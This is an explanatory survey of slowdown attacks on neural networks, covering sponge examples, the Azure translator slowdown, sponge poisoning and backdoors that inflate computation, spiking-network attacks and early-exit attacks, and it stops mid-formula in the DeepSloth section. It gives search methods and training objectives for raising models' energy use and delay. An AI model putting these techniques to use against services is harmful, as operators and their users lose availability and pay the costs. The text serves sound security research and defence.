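# Adversarial exploitation of input-dependent computation in neural networks

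## How the cost of a neural network comes to depend on its input

A neural network computes its output by passing an input through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with stored weights (also called parameters) and passes the result on. In the simplest designs, two photographs of the same size take the same number of operations, even if one shows a blank wall and the other a crowded street. Many networks now use input-dependent computation, which means that how much computation they perform, or which parts of it, can vary even among inputs of the same size.

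Designers let a network's computation vary with its input to save time and energy. This variation also creates an opportunity for attackers who control the input, and sometimes for those who control the training data or the weights. A slowdown attack is any deliberate attempt to increase the computation, time or energy a model uses per request. In some designs, an attacker can also exploit the variation to change the model's output.

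A static model uses the same parameters and the same computational graph (which operations run, and in what order) for every input, while a dynamic network adapts its structure or parameters to each input (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Dynamic Neural Networks*). The reason to adapt is that inputs differ in difficulty, and a network large enough for the hard ones is larger than most inputs need (Montello, Güldenring and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks*).

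### Where the variation comes from

One reason a network uses more energy on some inputs than on others is that some chips skip multiplications by zero, which contribute nothing to the result. A network's internal values often include many zeros, and their share, called activation sparsity, varies with the input. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard software on ordinary graphics processors generally does not skip scattered zeros, so there is little saving for an attacker to remove.

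Other designs skip parts of the network. An early exit is a classifier attached to an intermediate layer that lets the network stop there if the classifier's prediction is confident enough. Some networks skip individual layers and continue with the later ones. Transformers, the design behind most language models, process text or images as a sequence of small pieces called tokens, and some versions drop tokens that seem unimportant along the way.

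In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router activates only a few of them for each token. The number of active experts is often the same for every token, but which experts run depends on the token. This choice affects how long a layer takes when an operator places different experts on different processors (expert parallelism), because the layer finishes only when its busiest processor does.

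The amount of computation a language model does also depends on the length of its answer, which is not known in advance. The model produces text one token at a time until it emits an end-of-sequence token, which stops generation, or reaches a limit the operator has set. Reasoning models also generate reasoning tokens to work through a problem before answering, and these usually cost as much as output tokens.

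Finally, many systems chain several model calls. An agent, a program in which a language model calls tools or other models, may make two calls for one request and forty for the next. Requests on a busy server also share resources such as the KV cache, which stores each request's processed context during generation. One long request can therefore delay other users' short ones.

Gu and colleagues see a common pattern in most of these cases, which they call intermediate-work amplification. Some stage of the system does work that grows with a data-dependent count, such as the number of tokens, active layers or tool calls, and the attacker inflates that count while keeping the input at its ordinary size. How fast the work grows varies considerably. Full attention, in which a transformer compares every token with every other, takes work that grows with the square of the sequence length. Generating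 text takes work roughly proportional to the number of steps, so an attacker needs a great many steps to force a large amount of computation.

### The gap between the average and the maximum

A small example shows what designers gain and what they put at risk. Take a classifier with exits at 25%, 50% and 100% of its full cost. Suppose 60% of ordinary inputs leave at the first exit, 25% leave at the second, and 15% run to the end. The mean cost per input is

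0.60 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 1.00 = 0.425

of a full run. The operator does the same job with less than half the computation, and may well buy hardware on that basis. An attacker who forces every input to full depth raises the mean to 1, which is 1 / 0.425 or about 2.35 times the usual cost. If the attacker controls only a tenth of the traffic, the mean goes to 0.4825, a rise of about 14%.

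An attack on an early-exit network can at most make it run every layer. This can take slightly more computation than running the same network without exits, because the extra classifiers also have to run. The gap between ordinary and maximum computation is often much larger for text generation, where an ordinary answer may be a few hundred tokens long and the limit many thousands.

*MOAT* (2026), a paper on defending image transformers, defines the weakness formally. Let C(x) be the computation used on input x, measured in operations, time or energy, and let C_dense be the computation used when the network skips nothing. The network is vulnerable if some change δ, too small for a person to notice, makes C(x + δ) approximately equal to C_dense while leaving the output the same or nearly so. *MOAT* argues that every design is vulnerable if it ties computation to smooth signals computed from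 the content. The reasoning is sound, because an attacker can follow the slope of a confidence score that changes smoothly with the input. But it doesn't establish how much computation the attacker can add, which depends on how close ordinary inputs are to the threshold and how much computation the design was saving. Gu and colleagues reserve "worst case" for a proven maximum, since most published attacks give only the most demanding inputs found by a search.

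### Hash collisions, floods and expensive requests

Security researchers knew of this problem long before neural networks were widely used. In *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, Crosby and Wallach (2003) attacked the hash table, which programs use to store and look up items quickly. A hash function turns each item into a number that determines which of many buckets the item goes in. Ordinary data spreads across the buckets, so each insertion takes about the same short time. If every item lands in the same bucket, the program has to search a longer list at each insertion, and inserting n items takes on the order of n² steps instead of n.

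This practically never happens by chance, but an attacker who knows the hash function can compute colliding items in advance. Crosby and Wallach did so for the programming language Perl. Loading their chosen strings took almost two hours, while a comparable set took 2 seconds. They also attacked a server running Bro, a program that watches a network for intrusions. Using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, they made it drop as much as 71% of its traffic after six minutes. Their attack on the web cache Squid was much weaker, adding about 1.7 milliseconds per request.

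Existing limits sometimes made the attack pointless. By default, the Apache web server accepted at most 100 header fields per request, and 100² steps is still a small number. Gu and colleagues call this an admission cap, which limits the work entering an expensive stage, whereas an emission cap limits only the results leaving it.

An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests until it cannot answer its users. Each request takes little computation, so the attacker sends an enormous number of them, and the defender responds by counting and filtering them. A slowdown attack makes each request take more computation. *ThinkTrap* (Li, 2026) reports that a single crafted prompt can trigger unbounded generation in commercial language model services, and that the attack stays effective under strict rate limits. An attacker can also combine the two approaches, since a hundred requests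 that each take thirty times the usual computation load a server as much as three thousand ordinary ones.

The remedy for attacks on hash tables does not carry over to neural networks. Crosby and Wallach recommended universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random so that an attacker cannot predict the collisions, at about the same speed as before. That works because it doesn't matter which bucket an item lands in. A network with early exits, however, is supposed to spend longer on a difficult picture. If it chose its depth at random, it would lose the speed or the accuracy that the exits were meant to provide.

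### What an attacker wants, knows and controls

Security engineers classify attacks by whether they damage availability, integrity or confidentiality. Availability means that users get timely and reliable access to a service. Integrity means that a system does what its owner intended, so an attacker who makes a classifier give a wrong label violates it. Confidentiality means that information such as training data or a model's weights stays private. These definitions follow the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, which puts confidentiality under "privacy". Slowdown attacks target availability. Many leave the answer unchanged, so an operator who monitors only accuracy may not notice them.

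According to *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025), research on neural networks concentrated on integrity and confidentiality rather than availability until Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs crafted to maximise a network's energy use or delay.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can calculate how each small change to the input would change the amount of computation. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only query the model or prepare the attack on another model and hope it transfers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. An adaptive attacker also knows the defence and optimises against it.

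Brachemi Meftah and colleagues catalogued energy-latency attacks, and the large majority of those on finished models are white-box. NIST describes these attacks as requiring only black-box access, which is possible but doesn't reflect most of the research. The white-box results may or may not carry over to a service whose owner keeps the model's weights secret.

An attack's delivery channel is the way it reaches the model. The attacker may supply the input directly, or plant text in a web page, document or tool result that the system later reads. Other attackers tamper with training, which is called poisoning. Poisoning can make a model misbehave on all inputs, or only on those that carry a secret trigger, in which case it is called a backdoor. Still other attackers alter the weights of a trained model, in some experiments by flipping individual bits in memory.

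The channel an attack uses is distinct from what makes the computation resource-intensive, which Gu and colleagues call the bottleneck. A crafted prompt, a planted document, a backdoor or a flipped bit can each make a language model run for far too long. The resulting computation is the same in each case, and the controls that can limit it are largely the same. The channel affects how long the attack persists and who can notice it, among other things. The table summarizes the combinations of channel and bottleneck for which Gu and colleagues list a published attack.

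| Bottleneck | Direct input | Retrieved or tool content | Training data | Altered weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer skipped zeros | Yes | None listed | Yes | Yes |
| Missed early exits | Yes | None listed | Yes | None listed |
| Overloaded experts | Yes | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Longer output or reasoning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| More calls in an agent or pipeline | Yes | Yes | None listed | None listed |

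An empty combination may only mean that nobody has tried it. *AESOP* (2026), a paper on attacking pipelines of several models, instead groups earlier attacks by whether they increase the computation in each iteration, the number of iterations, or the number of outputs that later stages must process. This grouping describes the bottleneck more generally but leaves out how the attacker gains access.

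### Measuring the damage

Most papers report their results as a ratio. The amplification factor (AF) divides the attacked value of a cost measure M by its value on comparable ordinary inputs:

AF = M(attacked input) / median of M(matched ordinary inputs)

The measure can be tokens, operations, energy or time. "Matched" means that the ordinary inputs run on the same model, settings and hardware, and belong to the same kind of task. Gu and colleagues warn against matching on anything that the attack changes. For example, comparing an artificially long answer only with long answers to ordinary requests hides the attack's effect. Where the attacker started from a particular ordinary input, they use the measurement for that input as the denominator.

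Even in a clean experiment, the measured amplification of the same attack depends on the choice of denominator. In the early-exit classifier above, the median ordinary input uses 0.25 of the full-depth computation, because 60% of inputs leave at the first exit. Forcing every input to full depth therefore gives an amplification factor of 4 by the formula, although the operator's total computation rises to 2.35 times its normal level. Comparing each input with its own clean version and averaging the ratios gives 3.05.

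The increase an attack causes varies even more from one measure to another, and converting between measures requires knowledge of the system. For example, *Groundswell* attacks object detectors, which propose many candidate boxes and then discard overlapping ones. Gu and colleagues report that the attack raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000, a factor of roughly 188, but total processing time only from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, a factor of 2.7. Time rose less because much of it is spent on steps the attack doesn't affect, and a processor can handle many boxes at once. Energy use also depends on the chip, since an attack that reduces the number of zeros in a computation uses no extra energy on hardware that never skipped them.

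Delay on a shared server also includes time spent waiting behind other requests. Gu and colleagues recommend reporting several latency percentiles for such services, including p99, the delay that 99% of requests stay within.

The token factor can also mislead when the baseline is small. If an attack makes a model answer in fifty words instead of one, the factor is about fifty, but the extra computation is trivial. The factor also leaves out the resources the attacker used. Gu and colleagues would like every paper to report these alongside the damage, separating the resources needed once to develop an attack from those needed for each use. Most papers report only the damage to the victim.

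### How the security community classifies the risk

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, already lists this imbalance between attacker and victim in its catalogue of general software weaknesses. The entry covers products that let an adversary consume excessive resources without doing equivalent work.

The usual reference for applications built on language models is the Top 10 list from OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software risks. The list's name for the category is "Unbounded Consumption". In the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* applied the term to applications that let users run excessive and uncontrolled inferences, meaning too many uses of the model or uses that take too much computation. The entry included floods of requests, unusually demanding queries and "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up the bill of a service that pays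 by use. It also included copying a model through its public interface, which has little to do with slowing the model down.

OWASP (2026) moved Unbounded Consumption from tenth to sixth in the current edition of its LLM Top 10, published in August 2026. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new list, says the entry's emphasis has shifted from denial of service to cost asymmetry, in which the attacker pays almost nothing and the victim pays a lot. It names reasoning models and chains of tools as cost multipliers, and treats request limits as insufficient without controls on tokens and spending.

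The ranking gives three-quarters of its weight to a vote among practitioners and the rest to a record of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases. It ranks the whole category, which also includes stolen credentials, so it is weak evidence of how often anyone has used a crafted input to slow down a working service.

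## Sponge examples: inputs that raise energy use and delay

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), first posted in 2020, examines whether a neural network can use very different amounts of energy on two inputs of the same size. The paper calls the difference between average and worst-case energy use the energy gap, and a sponge example is an input that pushes the network towards the worst case. The researchers held the number of characters in a text and the number of pixels in an image fixed, so an attacker could not succeed by sending more data. Much of the later work on slowdown attacks builds on this paper.

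The energy a chip uses to process one input is

E = (P_static + α C V² f) × t

Here P_static is the power the chip draws when idle, α is the active share of its circuits, C is their capacitance, V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency and t is the running time. Someone who only supplies an input cannot set the voltage or the capacitance, but the input can affect how long the chip runs (t) and how much of it is active (α). Shumailov and colleagues had a hypothesis about each of these two effects.

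### Longer computations and fewer zeros

Their hypothesis about running time concerns language models. A tokeniser splits each text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get one token each, while rare words are split into several. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of "athazagoraphobia", a 16-letter word that common English vocabularies split into 4 tokens. A single typing mistake raises this to 7, and a string of the same length in which every character is a separate token has 16.

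In the translation models studied, each step of writing the output depends on all the input tokens and all the output so far. An input that splits into more tokens makes every step require more computation, and one that leads to a longer translation adds steps. The two effects multiply, so energy use can grow with the square of the length.

The other hypothesis concerns activation sparsity. After each layer, many image networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Some chips skip these zeros and also compress them when moving data to and from memory. An input that produces fewer zeros reduces that saving, even though the network runs the same layers in the same order.

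### Two ways to search for expensive inputs

Shumailov and colleagues searched for sponge examples mainly with a genetic algorithm. It starts with a pool of random inputs, typically 1,000, and measures how much energy or time the model uses to process each one. It keeps the tenth that use the most and combines them in pairs, joining the left part of one text to the right part of another, or taking some pixels from each of two images. It then changes a few words or pixels at random and repeats. Most of the text searches levelled off within 100 rounds.

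This method needs no knowledge of the network if the attacker can measure its running time or energy use from outside. A white-box attacker can instead score each input by the estimated number of operations it requires, which is less noisy than measured running time.

The second method, L-BFGS, is a standard optimisation algorithm that follows the slope of a function. It requires the model's parameters, and here it adjusts an image to minimise

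−Σ ‖a_l‖₂

where a_l is the list of activations (internal values) in layer l and ‖a_l‖₂ is its length as a vector. Minimising this expression makes the activations larger in all layers at once. Shumailov and colleagues used it only on images, because text consists of discrete symbols and has no slope to follow. The objective is also somewhat indirect. A chip that skips zeros saves nothing extra when an active value is small, so the attacker would really like more non-zero values, and larger ones don't help.

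### What the search achieved on language models

The table gives the energy that a graphics processor (GPU) used on random strings and on white-box sponge examples, divided by the energy it used on natural text of the same length. The first three tasks come from standard tests of language understanding.

| Task | Characters | Random text | Sponge example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable (CoLA) | 50 | 1.86 | 2.06 |
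| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 50 | 1.95 | 2.16 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to (WSC) | 15 | 3.15 | 8.89 |
| The same pronoun task | 50 | 13.50 | 26.64 |
| English to French | 15 | 2.72 | 4.32 |
| English to German, 2016 model | 15 | 1.55 | 27.84 |
| English to German, 2018 model | 15 | 1.36 | 30.81 |
| English to Russian | 15 | 2.76 | 26.43 |

The well-known increase in energy use of about 30 times occurred in some translation models, although English-to-French translation increased it only about four times. The increase on the pronoun task was nearly as large as the highest translation figures when inputs were 50 characters long. On the two sentence-judging tasks, energy use only doubled and delay rose by at most 30%.

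Random text is a useful baseline because an attacker can produce it without effort. On the pronoun task, random 50-character strings made the model use 13.5 times as much energy as natural text did, and the search only doubled that. In English-to-German translation, random text raised energy use by only about half, so nearly all of the effect came from the search. This is probably because almost any nonsense splits into many tokens, but few nonsense strings cause a translation model to produce long output. Later attacks on language models increase output length directly by delaying the end-of-sequence token.

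Blind attacks, in which the attacker prepares an input on one model and sends it to another without taking any measurements, were much weaker. Shumailov and colleagues built sponge examples that raised GPU energy by a factor of about 41 on the 2016 English–German model, but by only 1.75 to 2.81 on three other translation models. Random text did almost as well on those three models in the earlier experiment, using 1.36 to 2.76 times the baseline energy. The two experiments had different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that the benefit of optimising a sponge example transfers to another model.

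### Microsoft's translator and the 6,000-fold slowdown

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked Microsoft's Azure translator, a commercial service, without any knowledge of its internals. They ran the genetic algorithm four times, each for 50 rounds with a pool of 500 inputs, and scored each 50-character input by its response time. Every run found inputs that took seconds, up to about 6 seconds. The baseline for natural text was 1 millisecond, hence the 6,000-fold slowdown reported in the paper's abstract. They paid for the service, sent one request at a time, and told Microsoft what they had found.

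The evidence for the six-second delay is convincing. Both the service's own timings and the attackers' measurements showed it, and some 50-character inputs produced translations thousands of characters long, as expected if longer outputs caused the delay.

The factor of 6,000 is much less certain. On the consumer graphics card in Shumailov and colleagues' own experiments, natural sentences took roughly 50 to 250 milliseconds to translate. A commercial service could be faster, but 1 millisecond is very fast for a model that has to write a sentence token by token. They suspected that Azure was caching translations, returning stored results instead of running the model again, because slow inputs became fast when sent again. If the natural sentences also came from a cache, the 1 millisecond is the time taken to look up a stored translation. If translation normally took 100 milliseconds, the same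 six seconds would be a factor of 60, and at 200 milliseconds it would be a factor of 30, about what the attack achieved in the laboratory.

The ratio also divides the slowest response time by the mean of the ordinary ones, so it is larger than a ratio of typical values would be. Shumailov and colleagues suggested that Azure's energy use probably rose by a factor in the thousands too, but they could not measure it, and their estimate relies on the same doubtful baseline.

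The test also gives some idea of how many requests an attacker needs. Four runs of 50 rounds, with 500 inputs per round, make 100,000 requests, and Shumailov and colleagues put their total, including other tests, at around 200,000. They assumed no limit on the number of requests. If the service caches its answers, the attacker can't repeat the best input and has to keep finding new ones.

### A cut-off for expensive inputs

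Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple defence. Before deploying a model, the operator measures the time or energy it uses on natural inputs and sets a threshold. When an input exceeds the threshold, the system stops processing it and returns an error.

A threshold limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If the operator sets it at three times the average computation per request, a sponge example that would have used thirty times the average is stopped at three. An attacker can still make each request use about three times the average, even with inputs that stay just below the limit. A lower threshold protects the service better but turns away more honest users whose text is difficult to process.

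Shumailov and colleagues thought a cut-off would often be enough against attacks that drain a battery. It is not enough for a self-driving car, because an error message in place of a picture of the road is itself a failure. For such systems, they recommend designing for the worst case and providing a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the lane.

### Why image classifiers barely slowed down

Most image classifiers resize every picture to the same dimensions and produce a single label, so an attacker cannot add tokens or lengthen the output. The attacker can only reduce the number of zero activations, which some hardware skips to save energy. On seven networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, white-box sponge examples raised energy use by only 1 to 3%. Shumailov and colleagues estimated these figures with a simulator of a specialised chip. The simulator counts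 memory accesses and multiplications and assigns an amount of energy to each.

An attacker had little room to raise energy use. In the simulation, skipping zeros cut the energy that ResNet-18, a common image classifier, used on natural photographs to 0.871 of the amount used without skipping. An attacker who eliminated every zero would therefore raise energy use by about 15% (1 / 0.871 ≈ 1.15). DenseNet-161 left the most room of the seven networks, with a ratio of 0.711. The same calculation gives an increase of 41%, but the achievable increase is smaller because some of DenseNet-161's internal values are zero for every possible image.

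The effect almost disappears in measurements on real hardware. Shumailov and colleagues ran MobileNet, a small network for phones, on a CPU and found that sponge examples used 1.5% more energy. They needed 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image to detect the difference reliably. On a GPU, readings varied by more than 15% from one to the next, which hid any effect.

Random images took less energy to process than photographs, the opposite of the result for text. Photographs of some subjects, such as greenhouses and howler monkeys, consistently took more energy than others.

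Müller and Quiring (2024), in *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks*, found out why. They noticed that the most expensive images, whether optimised or natural, have large areas of flat colour. A convolutional layer looks for small patterns such as edges. Where the picture is flat it finds none, and its outputs cluster tightly around zero. The next step, batch normalisation, rescales and shifts those outputs using constants learned in training:

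bn(x) = γ (x − μ) / √(v + ε) + β

Here μ and v are the average and variance seen in training, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. When γ is positive, the result is positive for every x above the threshold

θ = μ − β √(v + ε) / γ

Müller and Quiring calculated these thresholds for several common networks and found that they are more often negative than positive. When a threshold is negative, values clustered near zero all lie above it, so ReLU doesn't turn them into zeros that the chip could skip. A busy photograph produces a wide spread of values, many of which fall below the threshold and become zeros.

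This suggested an attack that needs much less computation. Müller and Quiring made almost perfectly flat images by drawing pixels at random from a very narrow range, and compared them with images from their own re-implementation of both earlier searches. On ResNet-18, 59% of the values after ReLU were non-zero for ordinary photographs, 67% for the optimised sponge examples and 71% for the flat images. Across the seven networks, the flat images did best on three, came within half a percentage point of the best search on three more, and fell clearly behind only on DenseNet-201. The earlier searches needed between 23 minutes and more than two hours to make one image, while the flat images took practically no time.

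If a flat grey square would look suspicious, an attacker can instead pick suitable photographs from a public collection. The photographs were about as effective as the square on the ResNets and MobileNet, and somewhat less effective on the DenseNets. Both kinds of image also work on networks other than the one the attacker tested, because nearly all of these networks combine the same three operations.

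The claim that inputs can reduce sparsity is well supported. The re-implemented searches gave densities close to the original ones, with average differences of 0.038 for the genetic algorithm and 0.023 for L-BFGS. But Müller and Quiring measured the number of non-zero values, not energy, and the two are far from proportional. In the original experiments on ResNet-18, about 15% more non-zero values after ReLU meant only 3% more energy. A flat image produces 20% more non-zero values, so it probably increases energy use by a few per cent.

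Stronger image attacks may be hard to find because an input has the most influence on the first few layers, and it would have to match many different patterns at once to activate everything there. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) describes a similar difficulty with object detectors. One group tried to build a single fixed perturbation that would make the detection network use more resources on any picture, and failed. The group then turned to the step that discards overlapping boxes, where the amount of work depends much more on the picture.

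### Spiking networks

An attacker can gain far more by exploiting sparsity in a spiking neural network. Its neurons communicate in brief pulses called spikes, and on chips built for such networks, a neuron that doesn't fire uses almost no energy. Designers want these networks for small battery-powered devices with always-on sensors. The usual measure of energy use is the number of synaptic operations, with one counted for each connection a spike travels along.

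Raptis and Stratigopoulos attacked three spiking networks that recognise handwritten digits, spoken digits and hand gestures. The inputs are streams of events, in which each position at each moment is either 0 or 1. With full access to the network, the attacker flips some of these values to make as many neurons as possible fire at every time step. The optimisation also rewards spikes for the original answer, to keep the label the same, and penalises large changes to the input.

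Crafting a separate disturbance for each input raised the number of synaptic operations by factors of 1.50, 1.61 and 2.60. The predicted label stayed the same for at least 98% of inputs, and on the gesture network the attacker changed only about 0.11% of the input values. But crafting the disturbance for one gesture took about four minutes on a powerful GPU, which is too slow for a working sensor that needs many answers per second.

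Raptis and Stratigopoulos therefore also built a single mask for each network, which the attacker computes once from 100 to 200 training examples and applies to everything the sensor records. A tampered sensor driver, or perhaps a fixed light in front of the camera, could add the mask. The masks raised synaptic operations by factors of only 1.09 to 1.24 and lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points, so an operator who checks accuracy has a reasonable chance of detecting the attack.

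The mask also adds little energy in absolute terms. For Loihi, a research chip made by Intel, Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimate that it adds 0.8 millijoules to the roughly 9 that each gesture already uses. At one gesture per second, that is about 7 watt-hours a year, less than a typical phone battery holds. The estimate leaves out the energy the chip uses when no spikes travel, so the percentage increase for a whole device would be smaller. The separately crafted inputs add 13.2 millijoules per gesture, a serious increase, but an attacker can hardly produce them in time.

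### Building the effect into the weights

An attacker who controls training doesn't need special inputs. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) introduced sponge poisoning, in which the attacker trains a network to produce few zeros on every ordinary input. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays another company to train a model, checks that its accuracy is good, and then installs it on a chip that skips zeros.

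Normal training minimises a loss L that measures the network's mistakes on the training set D. The attacker subtracts a second term, computed on a small part P of the data:

minimise Σ_D L(x, y, w) − λ Σ_P E(x, w)

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, w is the network's weights, and λ sets the strength of the attack. E approximates the number of non-zero activations by adding φ² / (φ² + σ) for each activation φ. With σ = 0.0001, an activation of zero adds nothing, one of 0.1 adds 0.99, and one of 10 adds almost exactly 1. Increasing an activation that is already non-zero therefore barely changes E, so the training mainly makes zero activations non-zero.

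Cinà and colleagues also tried the older objective, which rewards large activations, but it failed. Energy use was 0.75 to 1.01 times that of a clean model, and accuracy on one network fell from 77% to 27% or less. The objective made activations larger without making more of them nonzero, and it conflicted with weight decay, a standard part of training that keeps weights small.

The new objective raised energy use in Shumailov and colleagues' simulator by factors of 1.22 to 1.57 at the stronger settings. Accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points, and it rose slightly on a data set of faces. The attacker tampered with only 5% or 15% of the training updates, and the share made little difference. The largest increase, 1.57, was on a network where skipping had reduced energy use to 0.627 of the full amount. Undoing that reduction completely would raise energy use by a factor of 1 / 0.627,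 or about 1.59, so the attack undid almost all of it.

To do this, the attacker has to alter the training procedure. Cinà and colleagues left open whether someone who can only add a few examples to the training data could do the same. *The SkipSponge attack* (te Lintelo, Koffas and Picek, 2025) describes a method that instead modifies the parameters of an already trained model directly and needs only a few data samples. It suits an attacker who obtains a finished model and passes it on.

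Cinà and colleagues proposed a trigger-activated backdoor version for future work. It would be harder to detect, because a customer who measured energy use on clean test images would find nothing unusual. By 2023, Chen and colleagues had built such a backdoor for networks that adapt their computation to the input, including multi-exit networks.

### Repairing and monitoring a poisoned model

Reversing the sign of the energy term can undo the damage, because further training then rewards zeros. Cinà and colleagues did this with their most energy-intensive models. The table gives energy as a share of what the model would use on a chip that skips no operations. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs, GTSRB contains images of traffic signs, and CelebA contains images of faces.

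| Data and network | Clean energy | Poisoned energy | Repaired energy | Accuracy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.749 | 0.922 | 0.770 | 90.9% → 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 0.689 | 0.894 | 0.713 | 87.9% → 85.5% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.767 | 0.967 | 0.858 | 92.9% → 92.7% |
| GTSRB, VGG16 | 0.708 | 0.956 | 0.912 | 93.2% → 90.3% |
| CelebA, ResNet-18 | 0.673 | 0.978 | 0.564 | 78.1% → 78.0% |
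| CelebA, VGG16 | 0.627 | 0.984 | 0.555 | 79.7% → 78.7% |

Repair worked well on CIFAR-10, and on CelebA it left the models using less energy than clean ones, which suggests that an honest developer could use the method to save energy. On traffic signs it recovered just over half of the lost efficiency for one network and less than a fifth for the other. Repair also takes about as much training as a new model. Cinà and colleagues conclude that a victim is better off discarding the model, but that is little help to a customer who outsourced training because of the expense.

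The customer could instead measure sparsity or energy before accepting the model. This would catch a crude attack, but it requires knowing what a clean model would use. The customer has no clean copy to compare with, and the clean models in the table range from 0.627 to 0.767, depending on the data and the network. If the customer announces a maximum, the attacker can lower λ until the model just meets it, but the maximum still limits how much energy the attacker can add.

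### Which hardware is exposed

The energy figures for sponge poisoning so far all come from a simulation. In *Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested the attack on real phones. They poisoned two small image networks and ran each one continuously on a phone with a Snapdragon 8 Gen 1 processor, which has a modern AI accelerator, and on one with the older Snapdragon 845. On the newer phone, a clean MobileNetV3 used 16% of the battery over the whole test, and the most strongly poisoned one used 21%. On the older phone the figures were 16% and 18%, from which they drew no firm conclusion. They suggest that more advanced accelerators may be more vulnerable because they provide larger energy savings, which the attack can remove.

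Their measurements of battery voltage, current and running time make even the result on the newer phone doubtful. The poisoned MobileNetV3 drew about 12% more power during most of the test but finished that part about 9% sooner. Multiplying power by time over the full run gives only about 2% more energy for MobileNetV3 and no increase for the other network, MobileNetV2. The battery display showed 20% used for the poisoned MobileNetV2 against 16% for the clean one, but a battery percentage is a coarse measure, and the phones also slowed themselves down when they overheated. The experiment shows that the attack might matter on phones, but better instruments would be needed to establish whether it does.

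An attack on sparsity works only if the network produces many exact zeros and the hardware or software skips them as they arise. Some specialised accelerators do this, and according to Müller and Quiring, so do some mobile chips and certain software for ordinary processors. Gu and colleagues point out that the usual GPU software does not, and Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that only hardware that skips individual zeros is vulnerable to this attack.

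A chip described as supporting "sparsity" isn't necessarily vulnerable to sponge examples that reduce the number of zeros in a computation. Nvidia's A100 GPU, for instance, can speed up a network in which two out of every four weights are zero. Those zeros are part of the stored model and stay the same for every input, so a sponge example can't remove them.

Longer computations raise energy use even without such hardware. When Shumailov and colleagues ran the same white-box sponge examples for English-German translation on three platforms, energy use rose 34-fold on a CPU, 41-fold on a GPU and 36-fold on the simulated chip.

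## Attacks that stop a network from exiting early

Skipping zeros modestly reduces an image classifier's energy use, and sponge examples undo only part of that reduction. Early exits can save more than half of a network's computation, so an attacker who disables them can do much more damage.

### How a multi-exit network decides when to stop

A multi-exit network has an internal classifier at each early exit. After the first block of layers processes the input, the first internal classifier turns the block's output into a probability for each possible label. If these probabilities satisfy a stopping rule, the network returns the most probable label and skips the later layers. Otherwise, the next block processes the first block's output, and the next internal classifier makes its own prediction. An input that fails the rule at every early exit runs through the whole network and gets its label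 from the final classifier.

Ideally, the network would stop as soon as an internal classifier had the right label, but nobody knows the right label of a new input. The usual substitute is how sure the internal classifier is. Write F_i(x) for the list of probabilities at exit i. A confidence rule stops the network when the largest probability in the list exceeds a threshold T. An entropy rule uses the whole list p_1, …, p_m and stops the network when

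H = −Σ p_j log p_j

falls below a threshold. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and highest when every label is equally likely. Some text classifiers use a patience rule instead, which stops the network once a fixed number of consecutive exits predict the same label, whatever their confidence.

The threshold determines how much accuracy the operator gives up for speed. Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, looked for thresholds that saved as much computation as possible while keeping accuracy within 5% or 15% of the network's best. On a 14-exit version of VGG-16, a common image classifier, accuracy on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 was 88% with the 5% limit and 79% with the 15% limit.

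They measured the savings with a quantity called efficacy. For each fraction c of the full cost, take the share of inputs that have finished by then, and plot it against c. Efficacy is the area under this curve. It is close to 1 if almost every input leaves at the first exits, and 0 if every input runs to the end. The area under a cumulative curve of this kind equals one minus the average, so

efficacy = 1 − average cost / full cost

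The three-exit classifier described earlier uses on average 0.425 of the computation of a full run, so its efficacy is 0.575. Hong and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives a higher efficacy for a network with few exits but makes little difference for one with 14. Their VGG-16 had an efficacy of 0.77 at the cautious setting, where the average photograph took about a quarter of the computation of a full run, and 0.89 at the looser setting, where it took about an eighth.

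### Why ordinary attacks can speed a network up

An ordinary adversarial attack makes small changes to an image to make a classifier mislabel it. A standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the classifier's error, while keeping the total change too small to notice. Hong and colleagues tried PGD on multi-exit networks, along with variants that target the internal classifiers as well as the final one.

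One variant, which averages the error over all exits, cut VGG-16's accuracy to 10% but raised its efficacy from 0.77 to 0.85. On ResNet-56, another image classifier, it raised efficacy from 0.52 to 0.82, so the attacked network used less than half its usual computation. The attack makes the internal classifiers confidently wrong, and the network still exits early because its stopping rule checks only confidence. Plain PGD targets only the final classifier and hardly disturbs the early layers, and most images still exit VGG-16 early.

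DeepSloth, the slowdown attack that Hong and colleagues built, uses the same search with a different objective. It looks for a perturbation v that will

minimise Σ_i L(F_i(x + v), ȳ), subject to ‖v‖_∞ ≤ ε

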